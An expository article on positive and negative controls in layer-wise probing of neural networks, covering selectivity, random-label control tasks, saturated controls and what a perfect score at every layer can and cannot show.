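# Positive controls in probing studies: when a control is too easy to show where a model encodes something

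## Probes, layers and the two kinds of control

A probe is a small supervised model, usually linear, that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations to predict a property of the network's input. For example, a probe on a language model might predict a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the property in a form the probe can extract. Researchers often train one probe at every layer and treat the scores as evidence of where the network encodes the property. Many also run a positive control by probing for an easy property that the activations must contain and that a working set-up must therefore detect. How strongly a passed control supports a claim about layers depends on the claim and on how the control's scores vary across layers.

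### How a layer-wise study works

Most current probing studies examine transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assigns each token a vector of numbers called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer's output vectors are called its activations, or hidden states. Layer 0 is the embedding output, before any attention or feed-forward block. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a probing study of models that answer questions about video, uses the same numbering.

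To probe a model, a researcher freezes its weights, runs labelled inputs through it, and records the activation vector at a chosen token position after every layer. She then fits a separate classifier, called a probe, to each layer's vectors and scores it on held-out items. The layer curve plots held-out score against layer. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov writes $f_l(x)$ for the representation of an input $x$ at layer $l$, and treats the probe as a function $g$ that maps $f_l(x)$ to a predicted value of some property $z$. In his example, $f$ classifies the sentiment of a text, while $g$ predicts parts of speech from the inner vectors of $f$. The two are trained on different labels at different times, and the probe's training doesn't depend on whether $f$ needs parts of speech to classify sentiment.

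*Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports an ordinary run of this kind on models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The probes were trained to predict the nesting depth (0 to 10) in a string of brackets, the truth value in a logic puzzle, and the arithmetic operation in each step of a maths problem. For each layer, the researchers fitted a regularised logistic regression to the hidden states at the end of each reasoning step, using 80 per cent of the examples, and reported accuracy on the other 20 per cent.

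Small choices in this recipe affect what the curve can show. A text yields one vector per token, so the researcher must choose how to get a single input for the probe, as the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) notes. In a model that processes text from left to right, the last token of the prompt is a popular choice because only its vector can reflect the whole prompt. The split into training and test items also matters. *Have I Seen Enough?* keeps all items from one video on the same side of the split; otherwise a probe might score well by recognising the footage.

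Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the layer curve for image classifiers. They trained a linear classifier on each layer without altering the network, and compared these probes to thermometers that measure temperature at many points at once. Fitting such a probe with the usual loss is a convex problem, so every local minimum is also a global one, and a difference between two layers is unlikely to be an accident of the fitting. On ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, the probes' validation error fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.94 after the first block and 0.31 after the sixteenth, rising only once along the way, by 0.01.

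Each layer computes its output from the layer below, so later layers can lose information about the class of a photograph but cannot add any. This follows from the data processing inequality, by which $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$ for any Markov chain $X \to Y \to Z$, where $I$ is mutual information. Alain and Bengio explain the rising curve by noting that the classes become easier for a linear classifier to separate with depth. They compare a photograph of a lion with a dump of its bytes. The dump may hold more information, but only the picture helps a person who needs to escape the lion. A rise in a layer curve therefore reflects a change in the form of the information, at least when the probe receives the whole layer. At a single token position of a transformer, the curve can also rise because attention has brought in information from another token.

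### Four claims about a layer

Studies that plot layer curves often use similar words for conclusions of quite different strength. The weakest conclusion is that a property is readable at layer $k$. On the ResNet-50 curve, the class of the photograph is readable after the sixteenth block, where a linear probe classifies 69 per cent of validation images correctly. Alain and Bengio built linear probes to test whether a given part of a model holds any information about some factor, which is this kind of conclusion. The result depends on the probe, the position and the dataset, and it does not show whether the property is also readable at every other layer.

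A stronger claim is that the property is first readable at layer $k$. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) gives a clear example in vision-language-action (VLA) models, which control robots from camera images and a written instruction. The probe estimates how far the robot has got with its task. The researchers measured the probe's $R^2$, the share of variance in progress that it explains, and how much its output changed when they swapped the target named in the instruction. At layers 0 to 4, swapping the target barely changed the output, and $R^2$ was below zero, worse than guessing the average. Both measures rose at layers 5 and 6, levelled off with $R^2$ between about 0.33 and 0.39, and dropped at the final layer, 17. Although the onset is fairly sharp, the researchers rightly describe the signal as broadly available and not localised to one site, because the plateau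 is long.

"First readable at $k$" implies that the probe does not find the property at any earlier layer. The precision of this claim is also limited by which layers the study probes. *Have I Seen Enough?* reports that its target, whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer, is at chance at layer 0 and rises with depth, but the main grid jumps from layer 0 to 40 per cent of the way up the stack. That grid cannot distinguish a property that emerges in the second layer from one that emerges just before the 40 per cent mark.

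The model computes the property at layer $k$ if the blocks of that layer derive it from something else. The standard example is factual recall. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a 2021 proposal by Geva and colleagues that feed-forward layers work as key-value memories. Under this proposal, a feed-forward block takes in a representation of the Eiffel Tower and outputs something that points to Paris. A layer curve taken at the last token cannot establish that the model computes the property at a given layer. The model might compute it at an earlier token in layer 6 and copy it to the last token in layer 12, and the curve would jump at layer 12.

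The remaining claim is that the model uses the property at layer $k$, so that its output would change if the information there were different. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a language model's representations, and the model then did better on sentences designed to test subject-verb agreement. This kind of intervention provides evidence about use that a probe's score cannot. Barez and colleagues note that a representation may contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. A low probe score doesn't rule out use either, because a model could use information that it stores in a nonlinear form, which a linear probe at that layer might miss.

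### Positive controls, negative controls and assay sensitivity

A claim about onset rests partly on probes that found nothing, so readers need a reason to trust those null results. Laboratory scientists address this problem with controls. A positive control is a sample that should show the effect, so if the assay detects nothing in it, the assay is suspect. A negative control should not show the effect, and any response to it must come from something else. For example, someone measuring an enzyme in tissue extracts will run one tube with a known amount of the purified enzyme and another with none.

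*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) uses both kinds of control, and one of its two sets of positive controls failed. Aptamers are short strands of nucleic acid that bind a particular molecule. The researchers tested AI-designed aptamers against several proteins and ran eight published ones in the same assay, four for thrombin and four for myoglobin. All four thrombin aptamers were strongly enriched, with log2 fold changes of 3.03 to 8.22, or roughly 8-fold to 300-fold. None of the four myoglobin aptamers showed measurable enrichment. None of the 53 random sequences used as negative controls crossed the threshold.

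A new design that failed on thrombin therefore failed in an assay that can detect thrombin binders, at least those as strong as the published ones. A failure on myoglobin is much harder to interpret, because strands previously reported to bind myoglobin failed too. The assay may not work for myoglobin, or the published strands may not bind under these conditions. Repeating the screen did not expose this problem. Two operators screened the main pool separately, and their scores correlated at 0.84 for both proteins, so the myoglobin measurements were as repeatable as the thrombin ones despite lacking a working positive control.

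Clinical researchers call the property at issue here assay sensitivity. The FDA edition of E10, the International Conference on Harmonisation's July 2000 guideline on control groups in clinical trials, defines it as a trial's "ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective treatment". If a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug does not work or the trial could not have shown that it did. The guideline recommends a trial with three arms, which adds a standard drug to the new drug and the placebo. If the standard drug beats the placebo, the trial's own data show that it can detect a working treatment.

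Much of the guideline's detail carries over to probing. The FDA text lists depression and anxiety among the conditions in which effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials, so a positive control can fail even when a study is done carefully. It also lists ways a trial can lose sensitivity, such as enrolling patients who tend to recover without treatment, which leaves the drug no room to improve anything. Sensitivity in the guideline is always to a particular effect. To show that a drug does not cause some side effect, a trial should ordinarily include a comparison drug that does cause it. A comparison drug that relieved headaches would show only that the trial could detect headache relief.

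AI researchers have begun to use the same reasoning in their experiments. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests whether language models can report interventions on their own activations. If a model reports nothing, the intervention may have left no trace, or the scoring may miss a correct report, so the researchers checked the two separately. A linear probe at layer 16 distinguished real interventions from sham ones better than any probe refitted on shuffled labels. To check the scoring, they ran the full pipeline on a known positive, a model fine-tuned to detect such interventions.

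Negative controls are the more familiar kind in probing, and a common one is the shuffled-label control. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) randomly permuted the training labels and left the hidden states and test labels unchanged. No real rule then connects the activations to the training labels, so a probe that still scored above chance on the test items would suggest a leak or some other fault in the evaluation. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) lists its controls in a table, on the principle that each should address one alternative explanation. A shuffled-label probe, for instance, addresses a different explanation from a probe on the hidden states of the model before training. A positive control also addresses one specific explanation, that the set-up would have missed the property even if it were there.

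### Reading a result against its control

A study with a target property and a positive control can come out in four ways at any given layer.

| | Positive control passed | Positive control failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Target found** | The set-up works and this probe can read the target at this layer. Whether the score reflects the model's processing or surface cues in the input is still open. | The set-up detected something, so it is not blind. Look for a leak in the target's labels, or a control that was never a true positive. |
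| **Target not found** | The shared pipeline is not broken. The target may be absent, or it may be weaker than the control, or in a different form or place. | No conclusion about the target. Repair the set-up or replace the control, then run it again. |

The myoglobin aptamers show why a failed control makes a null result useless. A positive result can still be informative when the control fails. According to the FDA guideline, when a medical trial shows that one treatment is superior to another, the finding is itself evidence that the trial could tell them apart. Likewise, a probe that reads the target well above chance on held-out items has detected something. Still, researchers should explain why the set-up missed an easy property but found a hard one before anyone builds on the result.

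Most of the trouble comes from the case in which the control passes but the probe does not find the target. The pass rules out many faults in the setup, since recording the wrong token, mixing up the layers or using an optimiser that never converged should have hurt the control's results too. It does not rule out errors in the target's labels, because the control has its own labels. It also does not rule out a weak target signal.

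A study large enough to detect the control can still be too small to detect the target. Suppose both properties are binary and balanced, and the study has 200 held-out items. Chance accuracy is 50 per cent, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level requires a score of roughly 56. If the probe reads the control perfectly, it exceeds that threshold by 44 points. If the model encodes the target only faintly, so that the probe's true accuracy is 55 per cent, the test will miss it about six times in ten. Detecting the target four times in five would take about 600 items, whereas 20 would be enough for the control.

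The same arithmetic can change the layer at which a property is first detected. Suppose the probe's true accuracy on the target is 50 per cent at layer 0 and then 52, 54, 57 and 63 per cent at the next four layers. If the measured scores match these values, a study with 200 items first detects the property at layer 3. With 2,000 items, the detection threshold drops to just under 52 per cent, and the property is "first readable" at layer 1, even though the model is the same. A control that scores 100 per cent at all five layers passes in both studies, so it can't show that the result depends on sample size. Such a control is saturated, meaning its score is too near the maximum to register differences in strength.

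Even with a larger sample, the target might be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or at a token that the study did not record. Early work tended to overlook this. Belinkov quotes papers that took low accuracy to mean that the hidden state does not represent the property, although one of them added the hedge "or rather, not encoded in a useful way". Current guidance is stricter. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from low accuracy as an inappropriate use of probing, and *Excess Separability* (2026) treats a negative result as weak evidence of absence, since it shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. A positive control does not remove that limit, but it shows that the null result reflects the activations and this kind of probe rather than a bug.

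### Two meanings of "control task"

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) gave "control task" its usual meaning in this literature, which is a task that assigns each word type a random output. If "dog" is assigned tag 17, then every "dog" in the corpus has tag 17, whatever the sentence around it. The pairing reflects nothing about language, so a probe can do well only by memorising it. Hewitt and Liang subtract accuracy on this task from accuracy on the real one and call the difference selectivity. Readers with a laboratory background would probably take "control task" to mean an easy task that the probe ought to pass.

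Hewitt and Liang's control task guards against reading too much into a probe's success, since the probe may have learned the labels with little help from the model's linguistic knowledge. A positive control guards against the opposite mistake, reading too much into a failure. Researchers still use "control task" in Hewitt and Liang's sense. Barez and colleagues define it as a task with random labels, and *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to positions in a chain of reasoning by giving all the states at one position the same random label.

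Using "control task" for both kinds of control can reverse the meaning of a result. If a probe reaches 95 per cent on a positive control, that is a good result. If it reaches 95 per cent on Hewitt and Liang's control task, it has memorised a great deal, and its score on the real task deserves less trust. Using the full name, random-label control task, removes the ambiguity. It also distinguishes their task from the shuffled-label control, in which the researcher permutes labels across examples, so a probe can learn nothing that carries over to new items. In the random-label task, a probe can learn each word's tag, because a word such as "dog" has the same tag in the test set as in training.

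## Random-label control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang worried that a flexible enough probe with enough training data could learn any task from activations that preserve the whole input. They developed the random-label control task to address this problem in an older kind of language model, but researchers still use it in 2026, sometimes to decide which layer to trust.

### How the task works

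The task keeps the texts of a real task and its set of possible outputs, and replaces only the correct answers. Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. If $C(v)$ is the random tag that they draw for word type $v$, independently of every other word, the correct answer for a sentence $x_1, \dots, x_T$ is

$$f_{\text{control}}(x_{1:T}) = (C(x_1), \dots, C(x_T)).$$

They draw the tags in proportion to their frequency in the real data, so a probe gains about as much by guessing common tags on the control task as on the real one. Dependency edge prediction has no fixed list of outputs, because the probe must point to the word on which each word grammatically depends, and the number of candidates changes with sentence length. For its control task, they randomly assign each word type one of three rules: point to the word itself, to the first word of the sentence, or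 to the last.

Five words and three tags are enough to show the mechanics.

| Word type | Real tag | Random label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| dog | noun | verb |
| cat | noun | determiner |
| runs | verb | noun |
| sleeps | verb | verb |

Suppose the training text is "the dog runs" and "the dog sleeps", and the test sentence is "the cat sleeps". The probe has never seen "cat", but on the real task it can still tag the word correctly if the activation for "cat" resembles the one for "dog". On the random-label control task that resemblance is worthless, because the two words drew their labels separately. The probe can get "the" and "sleeps" right by remembering them, and it can only guess at "cat". (The word "sleeps" happened to draw its real tag, which will occur now and then.)

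This gives the task a ceiling below 100 per cent. If a share $s$ of the test tokens belongs to word types that occur in the training set, and chance accuracy is $c$, the best expected score is $s + (1-s)c$. In the example, $s$ is 2/3 and $c$ is 1/3, so the ceiling is 7/9, or 78 per cent. In a large corpus, most test words also occur in training, so the ceiling is much higher.

To reach the ceiling, a probe must identify the word from each activation and store an arbitrary label for it. How well it can store labels depends on its capacity, but whether it can identify the word also depends on the activations. Much of the later argument about the method arises because accuracy on the control task therefore depends on both the probe and the activations.

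### The ELMo results

Hewitt and Liang tested the method on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers on top of a character-based word embedding. They trained probes on the first recurrent layer, ELMo1, using the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English sentences annotated by hand for grammar. The multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) in the table are small neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer, unless the table gives another number.

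| Part-of-speech probe on ELMo1 | Real task | Random-label control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

On the real task, the linear probe and the one-hidden-layer MLP are 0.1 points apart, so those scores alone give no reason to prefer either. But the MLP also learned a meaningless assignment of tags with 92.8 per cent accuracy, so its 97.3 per cent on the real task is weak evidence that the activations organise words by part of speech. The linear probe also memorised a good deal. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 12 points on the random labels but only 0.1 points on the real task. Dropout, then the most popular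 way to restrain a probe, did not help here. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the 1,000-unit MLP's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1.

The probes' mistakes suggest the same conclusion. The MLP often tagged words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe more often tagged them correctly. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP detected separate signs of a plural and a proper noun, then combined them itself. If so, its extra capacity allowed it to construct a distinction that the activations did not encode.

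The results were more extreme on dependency edges. The one-hidden-layer MLP scored 92.3 per cent on the real edges and 93.0 per cent on the random control task, a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, scored 89.0 and 82.4 per cent, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7 for this probe's selectivity, but its table lists that number for the version with dropout.) Even after tuning for selectivity, the most accurate probe on this task was an MLP. A bilinear probe may therefore be unable to extract some of ELMo's information about syntax, in which case choosing the most selective probe would miss it.

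### Comparing layers by selectivity

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech slightly better from ELMo1 than from ELMo2, the second recurrent layer. Hewitt and Liang ran the same linear probe on both, and on Proj0, the output of a recurrent network with untrained weights that takes ELMo's word embeddings as input. In the table below, the random-label scores for Proj0 and ELMo2 are the published accuracy minus the published selectivity.

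| Representation | Real task | Random-label control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proj0 (untrained) | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The probe is 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo1 than on ELMo2, but its selectivity is 5.4 points higher on ELMo2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that ELMo1's small advantage in accuracy may come from word identity rather than grammar. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and the probe can read it more easily from ELMo1, which is closer to the word embeddings. They similarly conclude that the probe on ELMo2 must rely on something the trained layer has added, because word identity is harder for the probe to use there than on Proj0. Accuracy alone would suggest that ELMo2 has learned almost nothing about parts of speech, since it is only 0.3 points higher on ELMo2 than on Proj0.

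That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it only indirectly. ELMo2's selectivity is 5.4 points higher than ELMo1's because its accuracy is 6.0 points lower on the random labels and only 0.6 points lower on the real task. The ranking of the layers reverses only because words are harder to identify at ELMo2, and the comparison does not measure grammatical information separately. When the real scores differ by more, ELMo1 can remain ahead on selectivity too. On dependency edges, the bilinear probe scored 89.7 per cent on ELMo1 and 84.5 on ELMo2, with selectivities of 6.7 and 6.2. The paper describes ELMo2 as the more selective layer under every probe, but these figures from its own table are an exception.

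### Selectivity when the real task is at its maximum

The problem becomes acute when a study applies selectivity to an easy positive control. Let $A_l$ be the probe's accuracy on the real task at layer $l$, $C_l$ its accuracy on the random-label control task, and $S_l = A_l - C_l$ its selectivity. Between two layers $j$ and $k$, selectivity changes by

$$S_k - S_j = (A_k - A_j) - (C_k - C_j).$$

If the real accuracy is 1.0 at every layer, the first bracket is always zero. Then $S_l = 1 - C_l$, so the selectivity curve is the random-label curve turned upside down.

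Suppose a probe detects whether a word is a number with an accuracy of 1.0 at layers 0, 6 and 12, and its accuracy on random labels at those layers is 0.80, 0.70 and 0.55. Selectivity rises from 0.20 to 0.30 to 0.45 only because accuracy on the random labels falls, so the rise isn't evidence that the model encodes numbers more cleanly at deeper layers. Any other two-class property that the probe detects perfectly from the same tokens would have the same control task, and therefore the same selectivity curve, if its labels occurred in the same proportions. The curve therefore can't show where the model encodes any one of these properties.

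A score slightly below the maximum does not change much. If real accuracy varies by at most $\varepsilon$ across layers, then the change in selectivity between any two layers differs from the drop in random-label accuracy by at most $\varepsilon$. The ELMo figures are close to this case. Selectivity rises by 10.8 points from Proj0 to ELMo2, and 10.5 of those points come from a drop in random-label accuracy. Plotting $A_l$ and $C_l$ separately, instead of only their difference, makes this visible.

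### The objection from a random network

Hewitt and Liang described their control task as one that only the probe itself can learn, by construction. If that were right, accuracy on it would depend only on the probe, and subtracting it from accuracy on the real task would remove the probe's contribution. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this assumption in *Probing via Prompting* after it led them to a contradiction.

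"Probing via Prompting" tested a new way of probing GPT-2, a transformer with 12 layers, and the two standard checks on a probe gave conflicting results. The method puts the question to GPT-2 as text and trains a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the input, to steer the model towards answering with the right label, rather than training a classifier on the activations. On a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, prompting tagged parts of speech with 13.14 per cent accuracy, barely better than always choosing the most common tag (12.58), while an MLP probe reached 47.89 per cent. By that measure, prompting learns very little on its own. But on the trained GPT-2, prompting did best of the three methods compared at the random-label control task, which made it the least selective.

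To find out why, Li and colleagues ran the random-label control task on the random network too.

| Method | Random-label accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Random-label accuracy, random GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 69.58 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression probe | 48.75 | 35.76 |

Every method lost at least 13 points between the two columns, and prompting lost 67. The columns would match if the score depended only on the probe, so Li and colleagues conclude that accuracy on the task also depends on the representation.

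The sizes of the drops are harder to interpret than their direction. All three methods trained for a single epoch, and a probe may need longer to learn from a random network's activations. Prompting also works through the network itself, so randomising the weights damages the method along with the representation. The two ordinary probes also read different layers, since the logistic regression used the last layer and the MLP used a learned mixture of all twelve. Despite these caveats, Hewitt and Liang's own figures contradict the original assumption, because one linear probe scored 71.2 per cent on ELMo1's random labels and 65.2 per cent on ELMo2's.

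An untrained network does not always lower random-label accuracy, either. Proj0 had the highest random-label accuracy of the three ELMo representations, probably because it keeps ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomises only the layers above them, whereas Li and colleagues reset all of the model's parameters. Papers that use an untrained-model baseline therefore need to specify which parts of the model are untrained.

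### What remains of the method

The objection hardly affects comparisons between different probes on the same layer. The activations are the same in every comparison, so a difference in random-label accuracy must come from the probe or its training. For example, random-label accuracy fell from 92.8 to 80.6 per cent when the MLP's hidden layer shrank, which is a good reason to prefer the smaller probe.

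If the researcher keeps the probe fixed and changes the layer, random-label accuracy shows how easily this probe can identify and memorise words at each depth. A high score on the real task is more suspect at a layer where the probe also memorises random labels well. But the difference between the two scores does not measure how much of the property a layer encodes, because the real task may not require the probe to memorise individual words.

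High selectivity makes rote memorisation of words a less likely explanation for a probe's accuracy, but it does not show that the model computed the property from context. This matters for claims about layers, because a probe could be very selective at layer 0, where the embeddings represent words in isolation and no layer has yet processed the sentence. In the five-word example, a probe on the embeddings can tag "cat" correctly because its vector lies near that of "dog". Random labels ignore such resemblances, so a small probe of this sort could score highly on the real task and poorly on the random labels.

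Current guidance is less cautious. Barez and colleagues list random-label baselines first among their standards for probing studies, and they treat high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. These baselines are a sound default check on a probe, but the ELMo and GPT-2 results show why interpreting differences in selectivity between layers this way goes too far.

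### Variants for other shortcuts

Probes can take shortcuts other than word identity, and researchers have adapted the control to cover these by changing which examples share a label.

| Control | How it assigns labels | What a high score would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random label per word type | Every occurrence of a word gets the same label | The probe can identify and memorise words |
| Random label per position | All states at one position get the same label | The probe can tell where in the text a state comes from |
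| Shuffle within a position | Real labels change places among states at the same position | The probe can predict how common each label is at each position |
| Shuffle across all examples | Real labels change places freely | A leak or fault in the evaluation |

The free shuffle in the bottom row is the ordinary shuffled-label control, and it cannot replace random labels assigned per word type. Its expected held-out score is at chance at every layer, so subtracting it lowers the layer curve by a constant without changing its shape.

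*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both of the position controls. The researchers took hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning and inserted each one into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Their probe predicts whether the insertion produces the right answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. At layer 29 of LLaMA 3.1 8B, the probe's AUROC averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks. (AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, and 0.5 is chance.) Probes trained on random labels per position reached 0.615, so the states carry usable information about position. Probes trained on labels shuffled within each position reached 0.552, which gives a selectivity of 0.284.

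The same study also has a more informative selectivity curve. Between layers 27 and 31, selectivity rose by 0.019, nearly all of it from the real task, whose AUROC rose by 0.019 while the within-position control moved by only 0.001. This is the reverse of the ELMo comparison. Readers can tell the two cases apart only because both studies published enough to recover the scores behind the difference.

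Templates are another common shortcut, because researchers often generate their texts by filling in a few patterns. In an August 2026 experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, researchers trained a probe to recover the current state of a simulated login session, such as "logged in" or "locked", from a record of events. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 4. The researchers then trained it on meaningless labels that depended only on the record's wording, and found that the high scores at early layers came partly from memorised templates. They used layer 18 for the rest of the work because they had more confidence in the accuracy there, even though it was lower.

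That was a reasonable choice of where to measure, but it does not show that the model tracks the session at layer 18 rather than at layer 4. The wording may simply be harder for the probe to recognise at layer 18, just as words are harder to recognise at ELMo2, and layer 4 may encode both the session state and the wording. Testing each layer on templates not used in training would distinguish these possibilities better than subtracting a control.

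*Improving Syntactic Probing Correctness and Robustness with Control Tasks* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) addresses pairs of words that often occur together. The researchers ranked attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, in the language models BERT and RoBERTa by how well their attention picks out a grammatical relation, such as the one between a verb and its subject. One of their controls breaks the grammar but keeps most of the meaning, for example by changing "introduced" to "introduction". Another pairs a word with an unrelated word from the same sentence and labels the pair as if the relation held. They then gave less weight to heads that also ranked highly on these controls.

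The correction changed where the relations appeared to be. Without the controls, heads in the lowest layers ranked near the top more often, and Ma and colleagues suspect that those heads respond to familiar word pairs whether or not any grammar connects them. On test sentences with unusual word pairs, heads chosen with the controls recovered the right word more often than heads chosen without them, by about 9 points in BERT and 4 in RoBERTa. This result supports a claim about layers better than a larger selectivity would, because it tests the chosen heads on new cases where relying on familiar word pairs fails.

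### Selectivity as a gate

Some studies use selectivity as a threshold for accepting results instead of plotting it. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) examines function vectors. These are directions that, when added to a language model's activations, make it carry out a task such as naming a country's capital. To test whether the activations also contain the answer, Nadaf trained 1,272 MLP probes across 12 tasks and six models. A prediction counts as correct if the right answer is among the probe's ten best guesses. Nadaf accepts a result only if the probe's accuracy is at least 0.05 higher than that of a control probe trained on randomly reassigned answers.

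The gate blocked six false positives, all on the task of naming an object's colour. The real probes scored high on the six models, between 0.82 and 0.88, but the control probes scored between 0.88 and 0.99. Very few colour words occur as answers, so a probe that ignores its input and always lists the most common ones is usually right within ten guesses. In contrast, one of the Gemma models passed easily on the task of naming a word's first letter, where the real probe scored 0.912 and the control scored 0.346.

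Nadaf describes this control as Hewitt and Liang's, but it behaves differently. The study splits its data by unique input, so no test input occurs in training. This makes $s$ zero in the formula for the ceiling, leaving only chance. The control therefore measures how well a probe can score using only the frequencies of the answers, rather than how many input-answer pairs it memorises. Scoring from answer frequencies was also the problem with the colours.

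A gate of this kind can also reject a real signal. If the control scores above 0.95, no real probe can beat it by 0.05, even if the activations encode the answer. Nadaf lists five task-model pairs in which steering works but every decoder fails. Three of them involve the colour task, where the measure left little room for a real signal to show, so those three failures are weak evidence that the answer is absent. Counting only the probe's top guess, or using objects with a wider range of colours, would make it possible for a real probe to beat the control by the required margin.

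### Controls that cannot fail

Some controls have only one possible result. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, for example, the probe reads the last token of the prompt, and at layer 0 nothing from the video can have reached that token. For a given question, the token's vector is therefore identical whether or not the evidence has arrived, so the probe must give both cases the same score. The paper describes the resulting AUROC as "exactly 0.500 by construction".

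A layer curve that starts at 0.500 and climbs looks like a discovery about where the model begins to represent the evidence. But the starting point would be the same for every property of the video, in every model of this design, trained or not. The usual rule for weighing evidence $E$ about a hypothesis $H$ makes the point exactly:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

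When the design forces the result, $E$ has probability 1 whether $H$ is true or false, so the last fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. The same holds for a positive control that is bound to score 100 per cent at every layer. In both cases, only an unexpected result is informative. For example, a layer-0 score of 0.6 would reveal a bug, such as an off-by-one layer index.

The video study also reports baselines that could have counted against its result. A probe on the raw image embeddings, before any transformer block, scored between 0.579 and 0.683 across seven models, while the main probe scored between 0.733 and 0.905. This gap is evidence because the baseline could have matched the main probe. The researchers also measured their shuffled-label control instead of assuming it would score at chance, and it ranged from 0.484 to 0.578 in nine tests. In the test with the highest control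 score, the main probe's 0.827 is a little less impressive compared with 0.578 than with 0.5.

Forcing a control to chance can still be good design. Another part of *Have I Seen Enough?* crosses two questions with two video clips, so that each clip holds the evidence for only one of the questions. Each clip therefore counts once as ready and once as not ready, and any measure that depends on the pixels alone must score 0.500. Reporting that score adds no evidence, but the crossing guarantees that the main probe's 0.727 on these clips cannot come from the pixels alone.

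## Why a perfect score at every layer does not locate a property

Suppose researchers probe a 12-layer language model for whether a statement is true, using a linear probe on the average of the vectors at all token positions. The probe scores at chance up to layer 7 and about 80 per cent from layer 8 onwards. As a positive control, they probe the same vectors for whether the statement contains a digit, and score 100 per cent at every layer from 0 to 12. This result is a reason to trust the recordings at layers 0 to 7, where the truth probe scored at chance. It doesn't support the claim that truth becomes readable at layer 8 rather than somewhere else, or show where the model processes digits.

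### The likelihood argument

Like the forced layer-0 score in *Have I Seen Enough?*, a saturated control cannot change the odds between hypotheses that predict the same result. A digit has its own embedding, so a probe can detect it whether truth becomes readable at layer 3 or at layer 8. If $E$ is the control's perfect score at every layer, it follows that

$$\frac{P(E \mid \text{truth readable from layer 3})}{P(E \mid \text{truth readable from layer 8})} = 1.$$

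A researcher who thought the two layers equally likely before running the control should still think so afterwards.

The truth probe's own result can change the odds. Suppose the probe has an 80 per cent chance of classifying a statement correctly at layers where truth is readable and a 50 per cent chance elsewhere, and that it classifies 16 of 20 held-out statements correctly at layer 5. This result is about 47 times as probable if truth is readable from layer 3 as it is if truth is readable only from layer 8 ($0.8^{16} \times 0.2^{4} / 0.5^{20} \approx 47$). The control probe would classify all 20 statements correctly in both cases, so its score does not change the odds.

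The control property here is whether a statement contains digits. One model might separate statements with digits from those without most widely at layer 2, and another might do so at layer 11. If a probe makes no mistakes at any layer of either model, the two accuracy curves are identical and can't show this difference.

A control that scores 100 per cent at every layer also misses some faults that a positive control would ordinarily expose, such as mislabelled layers. If a bug saves layer 2's vectors under layer 8, the control still scores 100 per cent at layer 8, because it scores 100 per cent on layer 2's vectors. It would also pass if the code saved the layer-0 vectors 13 times under 13 different names. Only a control whose scores should differ between layers can detect that the layers are in the wrong order.

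When all 13 layers have the same score, software that reports a single best layer picks it using only its tie-breaking rule. It reports layer 0 if the rule takes the earliest maximum and layer 12 if the rule takes the latest.

### Information and ease of extraction

A flat curve may look like a peculiarity of easy properties. If probes measured only how much information a layer holds, however, the curve would be flat for hard properties too. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, treat probing as a way to estimate the mutual information between a property $T$ and a representation $R$:

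$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R).$$

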